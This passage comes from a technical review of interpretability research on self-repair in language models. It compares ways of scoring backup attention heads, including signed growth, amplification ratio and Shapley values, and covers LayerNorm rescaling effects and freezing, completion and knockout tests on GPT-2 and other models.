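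The indirect evidence is mixed. The full score ranged only from 0.934 to 0.945 over four samples of prompts, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.036. But a paired test gave p = 0.064 for a slightly larger gap of 0.043, between signed growth and a variant that divides the two effects instead of subtracting them. A difference of this size is hard to establish with eight positives. The mathematical argument for both centring and weighting is much stronger than the empirical one.

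Gong and colleagues define centring with the p0-weighted mean, so their centring-only version is presumably the one that can inflate a change to 40,707. They also don't report a version that subtracts the plain mean and uses no weights. That version would remove shared shifts without the inflation, so it is unclear how much shared shifts themselves harm the ranking. The inflation evidently did little harm to the ranking, perhaps because it affected most heads similarly, and ROC-AUC depends only on their order.

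### Direct and ablation-based impact in the Hydra effect study

McGrath and colleagues used centred logits to test whether two ways of rating a layer agree. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. One prompt names Honus Wagner and ends with "professionally plays the sport of", where the correct continuation is "baseball". Both ratings are based on the centred logit of the token to which the intact model assigns the highest probability.

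The direct rating measures a layer's direct effect on the logits. McGrath and colleagues took the layer's output, divided it by the normalisation factor from the intact run, and multiplied it by the model's final matrix. Holding the factor fixed makes the layers' contributions add up. For the ablation-based rating, they resample-ablated the layer and recorded the change in the same centred logit. They used 15 replacement prompts because the effect varied a lot from one replacement to another.

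McGrath and colleagues found that the ablation-based rating was smaller than the direct one for most prompts and layers, and that the two were only weakly correlated outside the late layers. One would expect the ablation-based rating to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and should also harm any later layer that relied on its output.

The explanation is that later layers compensate for the ablation. After each ablation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in all the later layers' direct contributions and compared the total with the direct contribution lost. The relationship was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. The later layers didn't make up the whole loss. The slope of the fitted line was below one for every layer past the thirteenth, and about 70% of the lost logit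 came back in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest.

This compensation has two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer contributes more, as layer 20 did after attention layer 18 was removed. The late MLP layers also normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lower it less when an attention layer that raised it is removed. At layer 23, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers. A component that compensates by suppressing less has a smaller effect after the ablation, so a search for backups that scores components by how much their effects grow would rank it low.

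The study measures one token's logit relative to the unweighted mean over the vocabulary, so a general shift in the logits of thousands of implausible tokens would appear in its results as a change in the favoured token. Averaging over prompts wouldn't remove a systematic shift. The correlation is probably too low for this to be the only cause, especially as McGrath and colleagues could trace the compensation to particular layers. But the 70% is a share of a centred logit and shouldn't be read as a share of lost probability.

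### What centring leaves in

The direct rating holds the normalisation factor fixed, but a real ablation changes it. Changing the factor multiplies all the logits by the same number, whereas centring removes only additive shifts. Each logit changes in proportion to its own value, so the change differs between tokens and centring does not remove it, whichever mean is subtracted. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87.

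GPT-2 normalises with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, S, before applying learned constants. If an ablation shortens the residual stream vector, S falls to S′, and everything that remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

Rushing and Nanda work this out for a head in the last layer, when only the final normalisation comes after it. Let D be the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit, measured with the original factor, and ΔD the change in D caused by the ablation. Dividing the altered stream by S′ instead of S multiplies the expected logit by S/S′, so the new logit is (S/S′)(logit + ΔD). Subtracting the old logit gives

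Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔD

Suppose the correct token has a centred logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. If the normalisation factor stayed fixed, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. The formula instead gives a change of 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in the normalisation factor offsets 38% of the drop, even though no other component has changed its output.

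Rescaling by itself also affects the answer margin, changing the gap between two logits by (S/S′ − 1) times the original gap. For the margin of 2.57 on the indirect-object prompts, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 would add about 0.05, as much as the average drop from removing one documented backup on its own.

### How often rescaling repairs the output

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text instead of a special task. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens from The Pile, the text it was trained on. They resample-ablated one attention head at a time and measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's centred logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation lowers a head's direct effect by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

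Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was rarely complete, and it varied widely between tokens even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation comes after the heads because the MLP runs in parallel with them.

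To test whether the normalisation factor shrinks, Rushing and Nanda took a last-layer head in the smaller Pythia-160M and kept the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above one on 90.66% of those tokens when they substituted output from other text, on 98.75% when they used the head's average output, and on 100% when they used zeros. They picked this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages don't describe a typical head. They tentatively suggest that components predicting the same token write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the total.

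Zeros can be especially disruptive. For another last-layer head in the same model, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it. In GPT-2 small, zeros changed the factor much more than the other replacement values did for one last-layer head, but all three had similar effects for another.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The ratio of self-repair to direct effect can take extreme values when the direct effect is close to zero, so they kept only the top 2% of tokens and limited each token's ratio to between 0% and 100%. An average of 30% could then mean either that LayerNorm restores about a third of the effect on most tokens, or that it restores all of it or more on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They treat the number as a sign that the effect exists,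 not as a precise measurement. In places they also describe it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity because total self-repair is usually less than the direct effect.

The rest of the compensation involves components that respond to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to individual MLP neurons that normally lower the correct token's logit and lower it less after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues saw the same effect in whole layers. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most helpful neuron in the final layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. However, the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

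These findings make the word "repair" somewhat misleading. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but the part of the repair that comes from LayerNorm looks like a by-product of putting the model into a state that no input would produce. They suggest that researchers avoid zero ablation, or freeze LayerNorm at its original values during the ablation.

### Freezing LayerNorm in the search for backups

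Rescaling is a particular problem for any score based on growth. Removing the primary name-movers shortens the residual stream, so every remaining head's output has a larger effect on the logits, even if that output is unchanged. If the rescaling factor changed by 2%, Fisher magnitudes would rise by roughly 4%. A head with a large effect in the intact model would then show noticeable growth from rescaling alone.

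Gong and colleagues tested this by recording the mean and standard deviation used by every LayerNorm in the intact GPT-2 small, then repeating all the ablations with those values fixed. As a check, they replayed the recorded values in the intact model and recovered its logits to within 0.001. With only the standard deviations fixed, the ROC-AUC for the eight backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from about 63 to about 18 of the 1,064. With the means fixed too, the ROC-AUC was 0.978.

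The backups' average growth fell from 0.076 to 0.062, so they kept 81% of it. The average for the other heads fell from −0.001 to −0.030, which widened the gap between the two groups. Rescaling therefore accounts for perhaps a fifth of the backups' apparent growth. It had also been raising the other heads' scores, and removing it made the backups easier to find.

Replacing zeros with average outputs, the other remedy that Rushing and Nanda suggest, also helped, raising the ROC-AUC of the unfrozen score to 0.974. This may be because average outputs disturb the normalisation factor less, though they also differ from zeros in other ways. The drawback of freezing is that each LayerNorm divides a changed stream by a number computed from a different one, a combination that never occurred in training. Freezing is best used as Gong and colleagues use it, to check whether the backup signal survives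 without rescaling.

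## Scoring a component after others have been removed

CoAx ablates each head twice, once in the unmodified model and once in a model that has already lost the primary set S. Let z0 be the clean logits, zᵤ the logits after ablating head u alone, z_S the logits after ablating S, and z_Sᵤ the logits after ablating S and u together. Then

intact effect = z0 − zᵤ

conditional effect = z_S − z_Sᵤ

Each effect has one entry per token in the vocabulary and gives the part of the logits that disappears along with u.

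### What each score measures

The Fisher magnitude reduces each effect to a single number. Gong and colleagues use the clean distribution as the reference for both effects. The magnitude of the intact effect is the ordinary ablation score, which measures how much the working model depends on u.

Conditional energy is the Fisher magnitude of the conditional effect. It measures how much the damaged model depends on u, regardless of how important u was before. Signed growth, the CoAx score, is conditional energy minus the magnitude of the intact effect, so it measures how much more the output depends on u after S is removed. The amplification ratio is conditional energy divided by the magnitude of the intact effect, which is the factor by which the dependence has grown.

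The scores can disagree completely, as four hypothetical heads show:

| Head | Intact magnitude | Conditional energy | Signed growth | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important, unrelated to S | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| Backup for S | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.058 | 30 |
| Works through S | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.1 |
| Almost inactive | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.00049 | 50 |

Conditional energy ranks the unrelated head first because that head was already important before the removal. LayerNorm's rescaling alone could produce the head's small increase. Signed growth ranks the backup first. The amplification ratio ranks the almost inactive head above the backup, although the almost inactive head barely affects the output before or after the removal.

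The third head shows why growth can be negative. If a head works by passing information to the primaries, it loses most of its effect when they are removed. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found many such dependencies in the indirect-object circuit by ablating pairs of its heads. They paired each of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name with each of the nine earlier heads that supply information about the repetition. In all 36 pairs, ablating one head reduced the other's effect on the answer margin.

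### The algorithm and its cost

The CoAx algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on a set of prompts and store its logits and probabilities.
2. Ablate each candidate alone, subtract the resulting logits from the clean ones, and average the Fisher magnitude over the prompts.
3. Ablate all of S at once and store the logits, which serve as the baseline for every candidate in the next step.
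4. Ablate S together with each candidate, subtract the resulting logits from that baseline, and compute the magnitude as before.
5. Subtract each candidate's magnitude in step 2 from its magnitude in step 4, and rank the candidates from highest to lowest.

In their main experiment, Gong and colleagues use 96 prompts and read the logits only at the position where the name should come next. When they use random replacement values instead of zeros, they draw one value per head and keep it for both states, because otherwise a difference between two draws could look like growth.

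The algorithm's compute is easiest to measure in forward evaluations, each of which runs one version of the model on all the prompts. With 141 candidates, steps 2 and 4 take 141 evaluations each and step 3 takes one, for a total of 283, excluding the clean run that the other methods also need. The algorithm computes no gradients. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, it took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

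A more obvious way to look for backups is to ablate each candidate together with each primary in turn and add up the departures from additivity. For three primaries, this pairwise version takes 567 evaluations (141 for the candidates, 3 for the primaries and 423 for the pairs), twice as many as CoAx. It also misses any effect that appears only when several primaries are ablated at once. Testing every candidate with every combination of the three primaries would catch those effects, but it would take 1,135 evaluations, and that number would roughly double with each additional primary.

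If the analyst later adds heads to S, the results of step 2 remain valid for the other candidates, so only the second half of the computation has to run again.

### Why a backup can look irrelevant in the intact model

Gong and colleagues prove that one broad class of scores computed on the intact model can't always identify backups, so these scores can't fully replace the second scan. A score in this class uses only a unit's activation, the derivative of the logits with respect to that activation, and the unit's intact effect. It must therefore give the same value to any two units that match on all three. If a backup and an irrelevant unit can match on all three, no such score can always tell them apart.

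To show that this can happen, they construct a small network that works like a switch. Let q be 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are missing. A backup unit b and an irrelevant unit n both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The network adds the following to its logits, where w is a fixed vector:

[q + (1 − q) · b] · w

The irrelevant unit doesn't appear in the formula. While the primaries are present, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b doesn't change the output. The derivative with respect to b is (1 − q) · w, which is also zero. When the primaries are missing, the bracket equals b. The backup then supplies the same w that the primaries did, and the output stays the same until b is ablated too.

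| | Backup | Irrelevant unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative, primaries present | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation, primaries present | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation, primaries missing | w | 0 |

Suppose w adds 2 to the logit of a token with a clean probability of 0.5. The Fisher magnitude of w is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1, so signed growth is 1 for the backup and 0 for the irrelevant unit.

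An earlier version of the preprint made a weaker argument, in which both units had zero activation in the intact model. In the current version both are active, so a high activation doesn't reveal the backup either.

The proof is sound, but it covers only information about one unit at a time, so it doesn't rule out signals that relate units to one another, such as whether a head tends to be active on the same prompts as the primaries. Gong and colleagues find that this signal, which requires no ablation, identifies the documented backups nearly as well as CoAx does. Even in the switch network, an analyst could find the backup without removing anything, because the derivative with respect to b changes at a rate of −w as q changes, while the derivative with respect to n doesn't depend on q. This second-order quantity exists in the intact model, but it relates the backup to the primaries, so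 it isn't part of either unit's record.

The proof also assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant on the prompts examined. If the primaries worked at only 90% strength, so that q was 0.9, ablating b would remove a tenth of w. A score based on the intact model could then detect the backup in principle, but the backup might still be hard to find. The Fisher magnitude is quadratic, so a tenth of the effect gives only a hundredth of the magnitude. Real backups are not perfectly dormant, so the proof doesn't settle how well intact-model scores find them.

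### What the difference between the two effects contains

The intact effect and the conditional effect differ because u interacts with the heads in S. An example with two primaries, A and B, and one candidate, u, shows which interactions count. The table shows how far one token's logit falls when each combination of the three is removed. The same arithmetic applies to each of the other tokens.

| Missing heads | Fall in the logit |
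|---|---|
| A | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 |
| u | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1.0 |
| A and u | 0.6 |
| B and u | 0.6 |
| A, B and u | 2.0 |

The interaction of a pair is the joint fall minus the two single falls. This gives 0.5 for A and B, 0.3 for A and u, and 0.2 for B and u. The interaction of all three heads is their joint fall minus the single falls and the pair interactions. The single falls add up to 0.6 and the pair interactions to 1.0, so it is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4.

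This is the Möbius decomposition. If E(R) is the joint effect of removing the set R, the interaction of a set T is

I(T) = Σ_{R⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|R|} E(R)

where |T| is the number of heads in T and E is zero for the empty set. The joint effect of any set is the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, where the "interaction" of a single head is just its own effect.

The conditional effect of u is the joint effect of all three heads minus the joint effect of A and B, or 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. Every term that doesn't involve u appears in both joint effects and cancels. What remains is

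I(u) + I(A,u) + I(B,u) + I(A,B,u) = 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.0

The first term is the intact effect, so the conditional effect minus the intact effect is 0.9, the sum of all interactions between u and the removed heads. This result is exact for any number of primaries and doesn't assume that the model responds linearly. The earlier version of the preprint derived the relation only after discarding interactions among three or more heads. That pairwise version would miss the three-way term here and count only 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

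The three-way term can be the only nonzero one. Suppose that any one of A, B and u is enough to produce the right output. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so every pair interaction is zero, but removing all three destroys the output. CoAx finds u if S contains both A and B and misses it if S contains only one of them. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) analyse the reverse case in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, using a function of three random bits that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help to predict the result. Some standard interaction scores for pairs are exactly zero for this function, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs and give values of plus or minus a quarter.

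Interactions can also have opposite signs and cancel. If removing A increases u's effect by 1 and removing B decreases it by 1, with no three-way interaction, then removing both leaves u's effect unchanged. CoAx adds the interactions before taking the magnitude, so u's signed growth is zero even though both interactions are strong. Removing A alone would have shown that u is a backup for A.

But the cancellation sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose u contributes 1 when either or both primaries are missing, and nothing when both are present. The two pair interactions are then 1 each and the three-way interaction is −1, so the total is 1, which matches u's contribution, whereas the pairwise version would give 2.

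MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris raised the same problem in an earlier post on measuring interactions. They point out that when the joint effect of several heads matches the sum of their separate effects, either the heads don't interact or their interactions cancel. The near match for the three primary name-movers therefore doesn't show that they are independent.

The decomposition also shows that CoAx's conditional effect contains interactions between u and S but none between u and the other candidates, so backups can still mask one another's effects. With the primaries ablated, ablating one documented backup lowers the margin by 0.102 on average, or 0.82 summed over all eight. Ablating all eight together in the same damaged model lowers it by 1.02. The individual conditional effects therefore add up to about four fifths of the joint effect, compared with little more than a third for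 the effects in the intact model.

### Subtracting or dividing

Signed growth isn't simply the size of the change in a head's effect. Let i be the intact effect and d the change, so that the conditional effect is i + d. Squaring gives

signed growth = 2 (i · d) + |d|²

where the product and the squared length use the centred, probability-weighted entries and are averages over prompts. The second term depends only on the change. The first also depends on the original effect, so the same change can produce very different scores.

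Suppose an effect has one dimension and changes by 0.3. If it started at zero, signed growth is 0.3² = 0.09. If it started at 1 and the change points in the same direction, signed growth is 1.3² − 1² = 0.69, so the subtraction favours heads that were already large. If the change points the other way, signed growth is 0.7² − 1² = −0.51. With thousands of tokens, the change can also be perpendicular to the original effect. Their dot product is then zero, and signed growth is 0.09 again.

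Dividing removes this advantage, since a head whose magnitude doubles gets a ratio of 2 whatever its initial magnitude. But the ratio is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero, as it should be for an ideal backup. In the switch network, the ratio is infinite for the backup and undefined for the irrelevant unit. For a real head with a tiny intact magnitude, a small measurement error in the denominator can move the head far up or down the ranking. An analyst could add a small constant to both magnitudes, but the ranking would then depend on the constant.

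Gong and colleagues chose subtraction partly to avoid such divisions and partly because the interaction decomposition applies directly to it. Both reasons are fair, but they don't show that subtraction is better than the ratio at finding backups. The ratio did at least as well on the indirect-object circuit, so its instability evidently caused few problems there.

Both scores can miss a head whose effect changes sign. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that head 11.2, one of the documented backups, contributes −0.36 to the margin in the intact model and +0.24 after the primary name-movers are ablated. The change of 0.60 is larger than either effect, yet the squared effect falls from 0.130 to 0.058. A score based on the average margin alone would give the head a signed growth of −0.072 and a ratio of 0.44. Head 10.7, which normally reduces the correct name's margin, goes from −1.25 to +0.27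 and would score even lower. CoAx may still detect such heads, because it uses the whole output and the difference between the two names is a very small part of a backup's effect.

The Fisher magnitude of d would detect these reversals without extra computation. But it would also give a high score to any head that stops working because it relied on the primaries. Signed growth ranks those heads at the bottom, which is better when searching for backups.

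### One removed set or many

A conditional score depends on the choice of S. Neuron Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) avoids this choice by averaging over many removed sets. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average effect of removing a component when all components are removed one by one in random order.

In the example with A, B and u, u goes first in a third of the orders, with an effect of 0.1, and last in another third, with an effect of 1.0. In the remaining orders it goes second, and its effect is 0.4 if A went first and 0.3 if B did. The average over all orders, 0.48, is u's Shapley value. It includes all of u's own effect, half of each of its pair interactions with A and B, and a third of the three-way interaction, whereas the conditional effect includes each of these in full.

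The Shapley value averages a component's contribution over all removal orders. This is useful for dividing credit among components, but it can fail to distinguish a backup head from one that contributes regardless of what has been removed. Suppose a backup head contributes 1 when all three primary heads have been removed and 0 otherwise. It comes after all three in a quarter of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the same as for a head that always contributes 0.25. The average also includes many badly damaged models. In GPT-2 small, about half of the other 143 heads are already missing, on average, when a given head is removed.

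Ablating a component after others have been removed can have the opposite effect to ablating it in the intact model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 118 heads outside the indirect-object circuit with their outputs on a sentence with three unrelated names. This lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they had also ablated the circuit. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two components, the Shapley value of the other heads is the average of 1.44 and −1.08, or 0.18, which is far from the effect in either case.

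Their paper mainly compares two extreme contexts. In one, the model reads the original sentence while a single head receives its output from the unrelated-names sentence. In the other, the model reads the unrelated-names sentence while a single head receives its original output. The difference between the head's effects in the two contexts measures its interaction with the rest of the model. For the name-mover head 9.9, the effect is 0.294 in the first context and 2.575 in the second. This is the largest effect of any head in the second context, but the head ranks only twelfth under ordinary patching, which uses the first.

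The first context is better for some heads. Nine earlier heads that supply information about the repeated name rank in the top 26 in the first context, but only one of them does in the second. Their contribution depends on other heads also processing the original sentence.

The size of the interaction also depends on the replacement values. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if everything downstream responds linearly, and that its upper limit shrinks as the replacement gets closer to the original output. The head rankings in the two contexts had a correlation of 0.919 when they replaced outputs with those from a sentence with the two names swapped, and 0.509 when they used a sentence with three unrelated names.

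We can't tell which heads a backup would replace from its strong interaction with the rest of the model. The four documented backups that behave most like the primaries all have larger effects in the second context, as they would if they stood in for the primaries. But when Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the primaries, the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 on the margin changed by at most 0.02, while the effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

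By this measure, three of the eight documented backups do not back up the primary name-movers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured only what each head sends directly to the logits. The newer measurements also include the responses of later heads, which may offset a larger direct contribution. Whether a head counts as a backup seems to depend partly on the measurement, which is another reason to be cautious about the labels.

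Aghilar and colleagues also consider many contexts, but they use the extremes instead of the average. They measure how much a component improves the output when added to each possible set of the others. The component's unique part is the smallest gain. Its redundant part is the gain when it is added to nothing, minus the smallest gain. Its synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain when it is added to nothing.

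In the switch network, the backup adds 1 on its own and 0 when the primaries are present, so its unique, redundant and synergistic parts are 0, 1 and 0. All three parts are 0 for the irrelevant unit. The method can therefore distinguish the two without an analyst choosing S. However, the primaries, treated as one component, get the same three values as the backup, and the values don't show which component can replace which.

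Aghilar and colleagues tested this on ten heads of the indirect-object circuit by running all 1,024 combinations. Head 9.6 had a unique part of −1.21 and a redundant part of 1.37, which they describe as consistent with backup behaviour. But 9.6 is one of the three primaries, and none of the eight documented backups is among the ten heads, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can find backups. The evidence for redundancy among the primaries is mixed, because the average synergy between pairs of them (0.272) was higher than their average redundancy (0.165).

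The circuit's full 26 heads would give 67 million combinations, and an exhaustive search over all 144 heads is impossible. Sampling combinations takes less computation, but it can miss the context in which a component helps least. The unique part then looks too large and the redundant part too small.

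## Testing whether the heads found carry the repair

Agreement with the eight documented backups is a weak basis for judging a score, because the list depends on an arbitrary cutoff and may omit other heads that compensate. Gong and colleagues therefore also intervene directly on the eight highest-ranked heads under each score and record the effect on the output.

Their breakdown of the answer margin suggests how much the list of heads leaves out. They project each head's output onto the direction that separates the two names to get its direct contribution to the margin. They then subtract the heads' contributions from the margin to get the contribution of the MLPs and everything else.

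| Source | Intact model | Primaries removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| MLPs and everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Answer margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The primaries contribute 2.52 directly to the correct name's margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28, so the rest of the model makes up about 2.24. The documented backups supply half of that, and heads outside the list supply the rest. Some of the repair from outside the list probably comes from heads such as 10.7, which stop lowering the margin. LayerNorm also inflates both halves, because the contributions use each run's own normalisation factor. Rushing and Nanda separate out this effect by splitting self-repair into changes in the heads' direct effects, changes in the MLPs' direct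 effects and a remainder due to the final LayerNorm.

### Three interventions on the selected heads

Freezing tests whether a set of heads X responds to the loss of the primary set S. Gong and colleagues record what the heads in X write at the last position of the intact model. They then remove S and hold X at the recorded outputs. If m is the answer margin, the loss from freezing is

L(X) = m(S removed) − m(S removed, X frozen)

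L is the part of the damaged model's margin that depends on the heads in X having changed their outputs. A head that writes the same vector with or without the primaries adds nothing to L, even if the model relies on it heavily.

The order of the layers limits what freezing can detect. Heads in the same layer all read the same stream, so removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 can't change any other head in layers 0 to 9. Only the 23 remaining heads in layers 10 and 11 can change. Two of the documented backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, so at most six heads contribute to the freezing loss for the documented set. Eight heads drawn at random from the 141 candidates include, on average, only 1.3 that can change.

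Completion starts from a partial circuit and adds the selected heads to it. The original circuit study called a circuit complete if it still matches the full model after the same heads have gone from both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, write the shortfall as

incompleteness = D(C without K, M without K)

where C is the circuit, M is the full model, K is the set of heads removed from both, and D is a distance between outputs. Gong and colleagues apply the idea to the primary name-movers. In the procedure described in the earlier version of their preprint, they replace every head outside the circuit with its average output, remove the name-movers, and compare the response of the margin with the full model's response. The full model barely reacts, but a circuit without backups reacts much more.

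Knockout removes the selected heads together with the primaries. The target is the result of removing the primaries and the documented backups B:

distance(X) = average over prompts of |m(S and X removed) − m(S and B removed)|

A small distance means removing X damages the margin about as much as removing the documented backups, even if the two sets share few heads. The test still depends on the documented list, because the list defines the target. Gong and colleagues also measure the KL divergence from the target's output. To see how much collateral damage the removal does, they measure the KL divergence from the intact model's output on unrelated text.

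### Each test has a different winner

The table compares the scores on all three tests. Co-activation ranks heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the primaries in the intact model. AtP* is a form of attribution patching that recomputes the gradients while blocking one layer's contribution at a time. Gong and colleagues measured the incompleteness in the first row, and the rest of that row follows from the definitions and the joint removals reported earlier.

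| Heads selected by | Loss from freezing | Incompleteness | Knockout distance (margin) | KL from target knockout | KL on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (primaries only) | 0 | 0.474 | at least 1.02 | not reported | not reported |
| Documented list | 0.57 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Signed growth (CoAx) | 0.90 | 0.236 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Amplification ratio | 0.69 | 0.258 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
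| Conditional energy | 0.03 | 0.181 | 1.71 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Co-activation | 1.97 | 0.403 | 1.79 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| AtP* | 1.36 | 0.309 | 2.70 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.499 | 1.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

A set of heads can have a large freezing loss without being a good set of backups. AtP* selects none of the eight documented backups, yet the heads it selects have a freezing loss of 1.36, more than twice that of the documented list. Heads that normally lower the margin may explain this. Freezing such a head restores its normal output, which lowers the margin, and the primaries are no longer there to outweigh it. Gong and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the margin. That ranking repeatedly selects 10.7, one such head, and has a freezing loss of 1.62. AtP* may well select the same kind of head, because it looks for large effects on the margin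 in either direction.

The freezing result is more useful as a check that a set takes part in the repair. The set found by signed growth passes this check. Only four of its eight heads are documented backups, but freezing the set causes a larger loss than freezing the full documented list, so some of the other four presumably respond too. Freezing the random control set causes a loss of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.37, about as much variation as one would expect when most of the heads drawn can't respond. The earlier version of the preprint described the freezing result as 55% of the self-repair. The current version more cautiously reports the loss without treating it as a share of the total.

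A second set of labels, which Gong and colleagues built from attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model, also includes unlisted heads. Three of its five members are documented backups, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6. The set scored 0.514 on the freezing measure, compared with 0.134 for heads from the same layers with similar effects in the intact model.

However, the heads that signed growth selects are less dormant than the documented backups. Gong and colleagues removed the primaries one at a time and measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a single selected head. The average fall rose from 0.046 with no primaries removed to 0.102 with all three removed for the documented backups, but only from 0.112 to 0.136 for the heads chosen by signed growth. This fits the formula for signed growth, which favours heads whose effects were already large.

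Conditional energy has the best completion result and almost the worst possible freezing result, probably because it selects whatever the damaged model depends on most, including heads that every computation needs. Restoring such heads to a stripped-down circuit makes it behave more like the full model whether or not they are backups. Freezing them has almost no effect if their outputs don't change when the primaries are removed. Removing them harms the model everywhere, and the KL on unrelated text is 0.47, compared with 0.09 for the documented list. Only one of the eight heads that conditional energy selects is a documented backup.

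The documented list itself ranks fourth on completion, behind all three conditional scores, so low incompleteness doesn't prove that a score has found the right heads. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the controlled comparison, signed growth lowers incompleteness from 0.474 to 0.236. The drop is from 0.75 to 0.21 in the abstract of the same version, and from 0.72 to 0.15 in the earlier version.

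On knockout, signed growth beats random selection by 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.34. Removing no extra heads is a harder baseline to beat. With only the primaries removed, the margin is on average 1.02 above the target's, so the average absolute difference is at least 1.02. With signed growth, that difference is 0.99, which is only slightly lower. Unless the actual difference with no extra heads removed is well above 1.02, the selected heads barely bring the margin closer to the target.

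KL from the target gives a clearer separation, with 0.17 for signed growth, 0.07 for the ratio and 0.47 for random heads. It is arguably the better measure here, because the difference between the two names makes up so little of a backup's effect. Of the three tests' main measures, it alone uses a reference output distribution. The ratio does at least as well as signed growth on every knockout measure, and its slightly worse completion result is within the spread between prompt samples. These tests therefore give no reason to prefer subtraction to division.

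Accuracy would be a poor substitute for either distance. With the primaries and documented backups removed, the model still chooses the correct name 71% of the time. Removing the heads that AtP* selects, instead of the documented backups, lowers accuracy to 18%. This larger drop comes from disabling heads with other functions, so it doesn't show a more thorough knockout. With the heads that signed growth selects, accuracy is 78%. In the earlier version it was 70%, closer to the 72% for the documented list.

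### Other mechanisms and other models

The tests so far concern one circuit. To see whether growth predicts repair more widely, Gong and colleagues removed each of four primary sets from GPT-2 small, then froze one head at a time. The sets were the name-movers, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, the heads that detect a repeated token, and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They used three prompt templates for each set, giving twelve cases. They computed growth on one set of prompts and the freezing loss on another, then correlated the two rankings.

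The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but small. It averaged 0.204 for the name-movers, 0.193 for the induction heads, 0.066 for the attention-steering heads and 0.030 for the repeated-token heads. The overall average was 0.123, with a 95% interval of 0.047 to 0.201. Growth gives some information about which heads carry repair, but it predicts their order poorly.

The rank correlation of 0.204 is low partly because many candidates are tied. With the name-movers removed, 118 of the 141 candidates are in layers that can't respond, so their freezing loss is exactly zero. With that many ties, even a perfect score would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.64, but 0.204 is still far below that.

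The experiments on other models use induction, because no one has documented individual backup heads elsewhere. For eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and let each score select ten more heads. They measured the fall in the log-probability of the repeated token after removing all fourteen, and divided it by the fall with ten random heads in place of the selected ones:

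gain(C) = D(C) / average D(random set), where D(C) = m(nothing removed) − m(S and C removed)

Here m is the log-probability. Finding the primaries, scoring the candidates and measuring the result each used separate sequences. Signed growth beat random selection on all eight models. Its smallest gain in absolute terms was 1.97, enough to make the repeated token about seven times less likely.

However, beating random heads is easy, and the other scores usually do it too. The averages below give each model family equal weight. The last column leaves out Qwen2.5-7B, where signed growth and both gradient methods have gains of about 22.

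| Heads selected by | Average over six families | Average without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
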